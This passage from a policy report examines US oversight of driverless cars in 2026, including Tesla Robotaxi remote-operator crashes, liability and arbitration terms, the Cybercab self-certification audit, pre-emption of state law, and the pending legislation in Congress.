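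Aurora's failure to report latency is easier to excuse than Tesla's, because nobody can drive an Aurora lorry remotely. Markey's office cited research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Several companies whose remote staff only give advice reported delays at or above that level, but delay matters less for them. The threshold is directly relevant only to Tesla, which gave no figure.

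Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that only Waymo used remote workers overseas, which came to light when Markey questioned Peña at the hearing. About half are in the Philippines and need a local driving licence but not an American one, which Markey considers a needless risk. They only advise the cars, so the extra tenth of a second of delay matters far less than if they were driving.

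None of the seven companies would disclose how often its remote workers step in. May Mobility argued that companies count these sessions differently, so comparing them could mislead. Waymo wrote that its cars resolve most of their requests themselves before anyone answers, so a simple count would overstate how often they need help. These are reasonable objections to ranking companies by requests for advice. They don't apply to remote driving, because Tesla could publish how many times an employee took control and how far the car went.

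Waymo gave enough information to set an upper limit on its human help. It has about 70 remote workers on duty at any time, which comes to 11,760 hours of work a week, and it provides about 400,000 trips in that time. Even if those workers were busy every minute, they would average less than two minutes per trip. The same calculation is impossible for Tesla because when Markey asked how many operators the company had in each place, Steakley named the two cities but gave no numbers.

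Markey's office argued that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims of autonomy. It would, but that wouldn't necessarily make the cars unsafe. A taxi that stopped safely and needed human advice on every trip would be expensive to run and not very autonomous, but it might rarely crash.

### Crashes with a remote worker at the controls

By October 2026 Tesla had reported five crashes in which an employee was driving a Robotaxi remotely. *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows* (Lambert, 2026) describes the two most recent, both from August, and reviews the earlier ones.

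| When and where | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | The car would not proceed. The operator turned left, mounted a kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph |
| January 2026, Austin | The operator took over to help with navigation and hit a construction barricade |
| May 2026, Houston | The operator was getting the car out of a dead end, drove onto a grassy slope and hit a tree stump at 2 mph |
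| August 2026, Dallas | The car was stuck between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV. The operator touched the SUV at 0.4 mph |
| August 2026, Austin | The operator was driving down an alley between a utility pole and a large rubbish bin, and hit the bin at about 1 mph |

A safety monitor was on board for the first two, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. The August crashes damaged only property.

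The operators hit stationary objects, mostly at walking pace or slower. Latency is unlikely to explain the Dallas crash, since at 0.4 mph a car moves only about two inches in 300 milliseconds. The operator probably misjudged the gap, which is easy to do on a screen. People in the driving seat also scrape parked cars in tight spaces. Motorhead notes that in four of the five cases the car had stopped or could not continue before the operator took over.

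Lambert remarked that every remote takeover in Tesla's crash reports had ended in a collision. This is true but proves little, because takeovers that end safely don't appear in crash reports. Five crashes would be a terrible record if employees had driven Robotaxis remotely 50 times, but a very good one if they had done so 50,000 times. Tesla withheld the total from Markey, so the crash rate can't be calculated.

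The five crashes are about an eighth of the 43 that Robotaxi had reported. If remote driving is as rare as Steakley wrote, it accounts for far more than its share of crashes, though it is also used in unusually awkward spots. Motorhead found no description of a remote operator driving in more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox. This is consistent with their policies and confirms what they told Markey, but it does not show that their way of rescuing a stuck car is safer.

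Tesla was slow to disclose the role of remote driving in its crashes. Markey had asked each company to describe any crash in which remote assistance played a part. Tesla had already had two when Steakley replied, but she did not answer that question or those on frequency, latency and internal policies, and cited trade secrets. Motional said it had had no such crash. Tesla published the descriptions of its two crashes in May, more than six weeks after Markey's report. It had not marked the driver as remote in its reports on either crash. It first did so for the Houston crash, according to Electrek, and it still listed its automated system as engaged in all five crashes.

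### Markey's request to NHTSA

On 31 March 2026 Markey (2026) wrote to Morrison, asking NHTSA to investigate the industry's remote operations. He accepted that remote workers "are not inherently unsafe" and might be an important backup, but argued that they needed federal oversight. He was also working on a bill to strictly limit how companies use them, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

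As of early December 2026, there is no sign that NHTSA has publicly replied or opened the investigation Markey wanted. The agency has opened other Robotaxi cases that don't concern remote driving. One is an inquiry into how Tesla certified the Cybercab. Another, NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), began in October after a member of the public complained that Robotaxis were speeding near schools.

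NHTSA could get the missing information without a new law. It could send Tesla a formal request, as it did in its poor-visibility investigation, asking how often employees take control, how long the delay is and whether the car itself enforces the 10 mph limit. Tesla might ask the agency to keep the answers confidential, but regulators would still have them.

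## Liability and the national rules Tesla asked for

If a Robotaxi injures someone while its software is driving, the victim has no human driver to sue. Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican and former car dealership owner, asked Moravy who would accept liability if a software error, or possibly a hardware error, caused the injury. Moravy said that if Tesla's automated driving system had a software error, "we would take liability for that event", much as a driver does today. CBS News reported that Peña answered "Likewise" for Waymo.

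This was one of Moravy's clearest commitments, but he didn't mention hardware failures, such as a broken camera or a jammed steering motor, or the employees who can drive a Robotaxi remotely. These omissions matter less because American courts already hold manufacturers liable for injuries from defective parts, and employers for careless driving by staff at work. The harder problem is what counts as a software error and who has to prove it.

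### How courts decide fault

After an ordinary crash, a court asks whether the driver took reasonable care. A driver who ran a red light almost certainly didn't, and the victim doesn't need to know why. A claim against a manufacturer is usually harder to win, because the victim must show that a defect in the car, such as an unreasonably dangerous design or inadequate warnings, contributed to the injury.

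At Level 2, one crash can lead to both kinds of claim, and a jury may divide the blame, as happened in the lawsuit over the 2019 Florida crash involving Autopilot. In August 2025 a federal jury returned a $243 million verdict against Tesla. The jury put a third of the blame on Tesla and the rest on the driver, so Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million. The other $200 million was punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others.

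In February 2026, about two weeks after the hearing, the judge found that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict, as Smith noted in his follow-up answers to senators. Tesla could still appeal. One jury's decision about older software doesn't determine how other cases will end, but it does mean that Tesla can't count on escaping liability at Level 2 by pointing to an inattentive driver.

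At Level 4, nobody in the car can share the blame for a crash. Suppose a driverless Robotaxi runs a red light and hits a cyclist. If the law treats Tesla as the driver, the cyclist only has to show that the car ran the red light. If the law treats the crash as a product defect, the cyclist may need experts to examine Tesla's software and data, and a neural network has no single faulty line of code for them to find.

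Moravy's comparison with a driver suggests the easier route for victims, but his requirement of a "software error" suggests the harder one. Smith regards the company as the driver, so he would choose the easier route. Tesla could settle the matter for its own cars by promising to pay whenever a Robotaxi breaks a traffic law and injures someone, whatever the technical cause.

### Arbitration and Tesla's terms of service

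A passenger's dispute may never reach a court, because companies commonly require customers to agree to binding arbitration in their terms of service. In arbitration, a private arbitrator decides the dispute in place of a judge and jury, often in secret and with very limited rights of appeal. Waymo (2023) included this requirement in its passenger terms, which also stop customers from joining a class action.

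Senators from both parties objected to binding arbitration. Cantwell said she would not let companies bring the practice from downloaded games and apps to cars. Moreno pointed out that a driver "does not have binding arbitration against somebody that they hit". Both were questioning Peña, who said each time that the subject was outside his expertise. In those exchanges, neither asked Moravy about arbitration or how his promise fitted with Tesla's own terms.

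When Robotaxi launched in June 2025, those terms ruled out punitive damages and limited Tesla's total liability for any claim to the greater of $100 or the price of the ride. Slashdot's *Tesla Begins Driverless Robotaxi Service in Austin, Texas* quotes the clause and gives the launch fare as $4.20, so the limit was $100. A driver who injures a passenger has no such protection. Courts often refuse to enforce limits like this after a serious injury, and Tesla may not intend to rely on it in such cases. But the clause contradicts what Moravy told Moreno, and Tesla could resolve the contradiction by excluding injuries from the limit.

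The passages Slashdot quotes don't cover arbitration. Tesla's *FSD (Supervised) Rideshare Terms of Service*, which apply to rides with a safety driver, contain the same $100 limit and require arbitration. A passenger must first write to Tesla and wait up to 60 days for a resolution. A single arbitrator then decides the case in the passenger's home city or county, and Tesla pays most of the fees. Passengers can use a small claims court instead, or opt out of arbitration by posting a letter within 30 days.

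Those terms are reasonable for a dispute over a cleaning charge but much less suitable for one over a brain injury, and few people will post a letter after a taxi ride. The clause also covers earlier disputes, including claims about "statements about our products". Read literally, it could force a Tesla owner who took one ride to arbitrate a complaint about how the company advertised FSD.

Tesla revised its terms for both services in March 2026, when it lowered the minimum passenger age from 13 to 8, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Robotaxis Go Family-Friendly* (2026). The details above may therefore have changed. Owners have a separate contract, Tesla's subscription agreement, which requires arbitration and limits any repayment to one monthly fee.

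| Injured person | Agreement with Tesla | Effect on a claim, if a court enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger in a driverless Robotaxi | Robotaxi terms, June 2025 | Limit of $100 or the fare; no punitive damages |
| Passenger in a supervised ride | Rideshare terms, before March 2026 | The same limits, and arbitration unless the passenger opts out |
| Owner using FSD Supervised | Subscription agreement | Limit of one monthly payment, and arbitration |
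| Pedestrian, cyclist or other driver | None | No contractual limit, and a right to go to court |

A stranger hit by a Tesla can have stronger rights than a paying customer inside it. Smith said the Florida victims could sue only because they weren't Tesla customers. He told senators that forced arbitration also hides patterns of failure from the public, and that it most harms people who can't drive, because they have the fewest other ways to travel. He would accept arbitration that was voluntary, open and subject to review. Congress can restrict forced arbitration, as it did for sexual assault and harassment claims in 2022.

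### Tesla's request to Congress

In his written statement, Moravy asked for a national framework for deploying driverless cars and for vehicle safety standards that suit them. He also wanted regulators "equipped to address the realities of this new frontier". In the statement, he did not name a bill, propose a budget for NHTSA, mention state laws or say which powers states should lose.

At the hearing, Cruz asked Moravy what risks the lack of federal rules created. Moravy replied that a patchwork of state regulations made production uncertain. He then said the country needed to "homogenize" the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards for purpose-built driverless cars. These are separate problems, because the federal standards already apply in all 50 states, and the 1966 law behind them generally bars states from setting a different standard for the same aspect of a vehicle's performance.

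Permission to operate driverless cars varies by state. Cruz noted that California makes companies give regulators data on their driverless operations, while Florida and Michigan do not. Even Texas, where Tesla has its headquarters, passed a law in 2025 that requires companies to get state approval for driverless cars and allows officials to revoke it if a car "endangers the public". New federal standards could make it easier for Tesla to build a car without a steering wheel, but they wouldn't allow Tesla to run it as a taxi in New York.

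### The Cybercab and self-certification

Tesla had a commercial reason to want new standards soon. Moravy told Cruz that the company had invested over $2 billion in a Texas production line for purpose-built driverless cars. He said the line would start with 1,200 jobs a shift and grow to 5,000 jobs. Tesla's Cybercab lacks permanent manual controls, and many federal standards are written for a driver who uses them.

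A manufacturer in this position can ask NHTSA for an exemption, but the law generally limits these to 2,500 vehicles a year, far too few for a factory of that size. It can instead decide that some standards do not apply to a car without a driver and certify that the car meets the rest. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, received an exemption in July 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating* that Tesla certified the Cybercab itself.

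NHTSA's inquiry into that certification, an audit query opened in September, covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles. The agency wants to see the process and technical data behind the certification and learn how far Tesla relied on deciding that certain standards did not apply. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, said the agency fully supports automated vehicles but must make sure companies follow the law, according to Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026).

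Tesla answered the agency's 21 questions, but the public version of its answer contains no information, as Rivers (2026) reported in November in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*. An audit query is a request for evidence, not a finding that Tesla broke the law. Tesla may have a good case, since a rule about what a driver can see in a mirror makes little sense in a car with no driver, but outsiders can't judge its reasoning while it is secret.

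Even if NHTSA accepts the certification, that will be little evidence of how well the Cybercab drives, because no federal standard tests whether software can recognise a cyclist.

In the Cybercab's case, NHTSA is already using its existing powers to change the standards, which also weakens Moravy's argument that Congress has to act first. The agency began work on eight new rules within a year, including ones on brake pedals, windscreen wipers, lighting and mirrors. The old standards stay in force until it finishes. Congress could set deadlines, but Smith pointed out that the agency has routinely missed earlier ones.

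Consumer Reports' *Letter to Senate Commerce Committee* (2026) sensibly proposes that driverless cars be exempt only from requirements for equipment that automation fully replaces, and only if the company provides safety evidence through a public process. A company could then remove the mirrors but not the airbags. Manual controls are a harder case, because emergency crews may need to move a stuck car.

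### The comparison with aviation

To support his request, Moravy wrote that Congress's creation of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in 1958 gave innovators the framework they needed to make America the world leader in aircraft. He wanted Congress to do the same for cars.

The dates don't fit Moravy's claim well. The Boeing 707, the airliner that established America's lead in jet travel, was developed under earlier rules and entered service in October 1958, about two months after Congress passed the law creating the FAA. But the federal government had been certifying aircraft since the 1920s, so aviation supports a broader version of his claim, that a strong industry can grow under strict national regulation.

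The strictness of aviation regulation makes it an awkward comparison for Tesla. The FAA must approve a new airliner's design before it carries passengers, whereas Tesla certified the Cybercab itself before putting it on the road. Moravy did not ask for approval in advance, but Senator Blumenthal wanted something closer to the aviation system. He told CBS News that he saw his and Markey's bill on road limits as similar to certifying that a plane meets FAA standards.

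Cantwell drew a different lesson from aviation, having watched the FAA's oversight of Boeing fail. She doubted that Boeing had understood its own software well enough. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. The FAA had left much of the certification work to Boeing. Formal approval is therefore not enough unless the regulator has engineers who can challenge the company's engineers.

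Smith told Senator Peters that the choice of model matters because people judge car safety by whether a change saves one more life, but treat any airline crash as an unacceptable failure. He thought automated driving should move from the car standard to the airline standard. After a crash, investigators would ask whether the system did at least as well as both a human driver and a competing system would have done, and better than the last system that failed. That test would get harder over time, so Tesla couldn't pass it for long by beating a fixed human average.

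### The argument about China

Moravy warned that if the United States does not lead, China will shape the technology, its standards and the global market, and will become the dominant vehicle maker this century. Cruz, Peters, Peña and Farrah made similar arguments. Farrah quoted *Beijing Review*, a Chinese state-run magazine, on the spread of Chinese systems to countries including France, Spain, Singapore and Saudi Arabia.

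Chinese competition is real, but it is less clear that state laws are holding American companies back. Smith wrote that a company in China has to negotiate with each city where it wants to run cars without a safety driver. If Chinese companies are advancing under city-by-city rules, differences in local rules can't be enough to stop an industry from growing. The comparison isn't exact, because China's central government may be better able to press its cities than the US federal government is to press the states. Still, Waymo built the largest driverless service in the United States under the same state laws that Moravy complained about.

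American law also can't open foreign markets. French and Saudi regulators decide which cars to admit, and France has already turned down FSD Supervised. A national framework could help Tesla indirectly, by letting it build more Cybercabs at a lower cost and gather a longer record of driverless operation to show regulators abroad. Weak rules could hurt Tesla's case there if they made foreign regulators trust American approval less.

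Another problem with the argument is that companies that all warn about China may want quite different laws. In his questions, Moreno attacked Waymo for planning to use vehicles from a subsidiary of the Chinese carmaker Geely, and Peña replied that a stable supply of vehicles helps Waymo grow and stay ahead of China. Tesla, which told the committee that over 95 per cent of its parts come from North America, would benefit from rules against Chinese vehicles.

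### Safety cases and a national data repository

Farrah didn't list Tesla among his association's members, and the association's proposal was much more specific than Moravy's. Farrah wanted the Department of Transportation to require every company to prepare a safety case, a documented argument with evidence that its vehicle is safe enough for a stated use. He also asked for a set of driving competencies that vehicles would have to meet, and for Congress to create a national repository of safety data, run by NHTSA and shared with the states.

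A company's safety case starts with a claim, for example that its car can carry passengers without a driver in central Austin, day and night, except in fog. The company divides this into smaller claims, such as that the car can detect pedestrians in low sun, recognise fog soon enough to pull over, and stop safely if its computer fails. It gives evidence for each, such as track tests, simulations and crash records, and lists its assumptions so that a reviewer can challenge the weakest part of the case.

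If Tesla had published such a document before the hearing, senators could have asked about specific tests of its cameras instead of debating whether humans drive by vision. They could also have seen how the company accounted for remote driving.

A long safety case can still be wrong. Cantwell worried that companies would offer reassurance in place of real oversight. Smith said a safety case must be "a living document" that outsiders challenge and the company updates for as long as its cars are on the road. In his opening remarks, Farrah did not say whether NHTSA would have to approve each safety case. Consumer Reports wanted independent verification and enforceable performance standards because it did not think companies should "grade their own homework".

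The proposals differ most on who checks the evidence and what happens to state powers.

| | Tesla | Industry association | Consumer Reports | Smith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of safety | Not specified | Safety case and driving competencies | Independent verification and enforceable standards | A safety case that outsiders challenge and the company updates |
| Data | Not specified | National repository shared with states | Repository that includes near misses and hard braking | Verifiable data on failures as well as successes |
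| State and local powers | "Consistent across all 50 states" | Add to the 26 existing state laws, not replace them | Keep them | Keep them |

Consumer Reports' broader repository would be especially useful in Tesla's case, because crashes are rare in a small fleet but hard braking and sudden swerves happen often enough to reveal a problem early. Consumer Reports would also let companies withhold true trade secrets but not safety data, which would rule out most of Tesla's past redactions. Companies might define a near miss differently, so NHTSA would have to set common definitions before anyone could compare their near-miss data.

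### Pre-emption of state law

Pre-emption means that a federal law overrides state or local law on the same subject. Congress can do this expressly, by stating what states may not do. Courts can also find implied pre-emption, for example because a company can't obey both laws or because the state law would obstruct the federal law's purpose. Congress can limit pre-emption by adding a savings clause, which lists the state powers it intends to preserve.

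Two Supreme Court cases that Smith described show how unpredictable this is. Both arose under the same 1966 law, which has a savings clause meant to protect lawsuits. In one, federal rules had let carmakers choose between airbags and automatic seat belts, and the court decided that a crash victim could not win a lawsuit over a missing airbag. In the other, federal rules had let carmakers choose between two kinds of seat belt for some seats, and the court allowed a victim to sue over the weaker kind.

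Pre-emption bears on Moreno's question because victims usually sue under state law. A federal law that overrides too much state law could weaken the liability Moravy accepted. Cruz said in his opening statement that a federal framework should bring "liability clarity" (Senate Commerce Committee, *Chairman Cruz*). That phrase could mean that victims would find it easier or harder to sue.

Smith tested the idea on a bill the House was considering, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 (H.R. 7390), and listed twelve questions its wording left unanswered. He couldn't tell whether a state could require a company to hold the equivalent of a driving licence, or whether a city could require manual controls for firefighters. One part of the bill would stop states from banning the sale of automated vehicles, while another would preserve state laws on selling them. It was also unclear whether a state could make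 a company update its safety case ten years after selling a car.

Clearer drafting could resolve some of these questions, so they count more against this bill than against pre-emption in general. Smith's political argument applies to pre-emption more widely. He compared local control to a steam valve on a boiler. If a worried town can restrict driverless cars, he argued, its residents are less likely to turn against the technology everywhere. He would advise towns against a ban, but he wants them to have the choice.

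In a national survey that Consumer Reports ran in December 2024, 52 per cent of adults wanted local governments to keep the power to decide whether and how driverless cars operate, and 21 per cent did not. Two in three wanted stricter safety standards for driverless cars than for ordinary ones. The survey measures trust rather than safety, and opinions may change as more people ride in driverless cars.

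If robotaxis are safer than human drivers, a state that uses local control to keep them out will have deaths it could have avoided. Waymo's record makes this a serious argument, but Tesla's driverless record was too short in 2026 to support it. A reasonable division would let NHTSA regulate vehicle design and performance and leave traffic law, tickets and emergency access to states and cities. Farrah's proposal to add to state laws is closer to this division than a broad federal override would be.

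### Whether NHTSA could do the work

Any national framework would depend on NHTSA, which had just lost at least a quarter of its staff. Smith wrote that the agency employs about as many people as one Amazon warehouse, and that its automated driving team has fewer workers than a single McDonald's. He said losing experienced staff would also make recruiting harder.

Moravy wanted to make NHTSA a "gold standard" for the world but didn't mention these losses. Cantwell blamed them on DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting effort, which Musk led in its early months. Tesla would have been more convincing if it had asked Congress to pay for engineers who could review its software, though none of this makes Moravy's request insincere.

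Reviewing one safety case properly could take a team of specialists months, and a company that updates its software every few weeks may need to revise the case each time. If Congress overrode state rules before NHTSA had those specialists, driverless cars could have less supervision than before. Congress could avoid this by delaying any pre-emption until the agency had its standards and staff.

### The legislation up to December 2026

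In May the House introduced its version of the surface transportation bill, which Cruz and Peters hoped would include rules for driverless cars. The BUILD America 250 Act would authorise $580 billion over five years for roads, bridges, transit and rail, according to the National Association of Counties (NACo, 2026). Its main sponsors were Sam Graves, a Missouri Republican, and Rick Larsen, a Washington Democrat, who lead the House transportation committee.

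A different committee, Energy and Commerce, handled the SELF DRIVE Act. At that committee's January hearing, the Center for Auto Safety (2026) objected that the bill applied only to Level 3 and above. The bill would not have covered FSD Supervised, but Markey and Blumenthal's Stay in Your Lane Act would.

The Senate was slower. In June its leading negotiators said they needed more time because several committees share control of the bill, according to Roll Call's *‘Time’s a-ticking’ on highway bill, senators acknowledge* (2026). The existing transportation law was due to expire on 30 September. In mid-July Ogozalek reported in *Graves* (2026) that the full House would not vote until after its August break. Two weeks later Shelley Moore Capito, the West Virginia Republican who chairs the Senate's environment and public works committee, was considering extending the existing law to 11 December,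 according to Ogozalek's *Capito eyes highway extension through Dec. 11 in spending stopgap* (2026).

Meanwhile the Department of Transportation went ahead without a new law. In October it set out a path for moving driverless vehicles, including lorries, from limited to broader use, according to *USDOT maps the road ahead for autonomous trucks* (Garner-Bunch, 2026). The department can rewrite its own vehicle standards, but it can't give itself a new power to override state licensing laws. Tesla may therefore get its updated standards well before it gets a single set of national rules.

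Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Cruz will lose the chairmanship of the Commerce Committee, and Cantwell, its senior Democrat, is the natural successor. She has been open to a new federal approach but wants strong oversight, clear liability and an agency able to enforce the rules. Markey's and Blumenthal's bills should also get more attention. Limits on forced arbitration also have a better chance of passing, since Moreno's questions suggest that some Republicans would support them. Any new law would still need President Trump's signature.

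The change of control may affect the transportation bill itself less. Wilson (2026) reported on 18 November, in *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*, that road safety campaigners had petitioned Democrats to abandon the bill and write a better one, but that Larsen, the House Democrats' incoming transportation leader, had played down the idea. Larsen had helped to write the House version, so the party already had a stake in it.

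No national framework for driverless cars had become law by then, more than nine months after Moravy asked for one. The SELF DRIVE Act will also lapse if it has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January. Peters, who did not run for re-election, will leave the Senate on the same day, so another Democrat will have to take up his call for a bipartisan section on automated vehicles.
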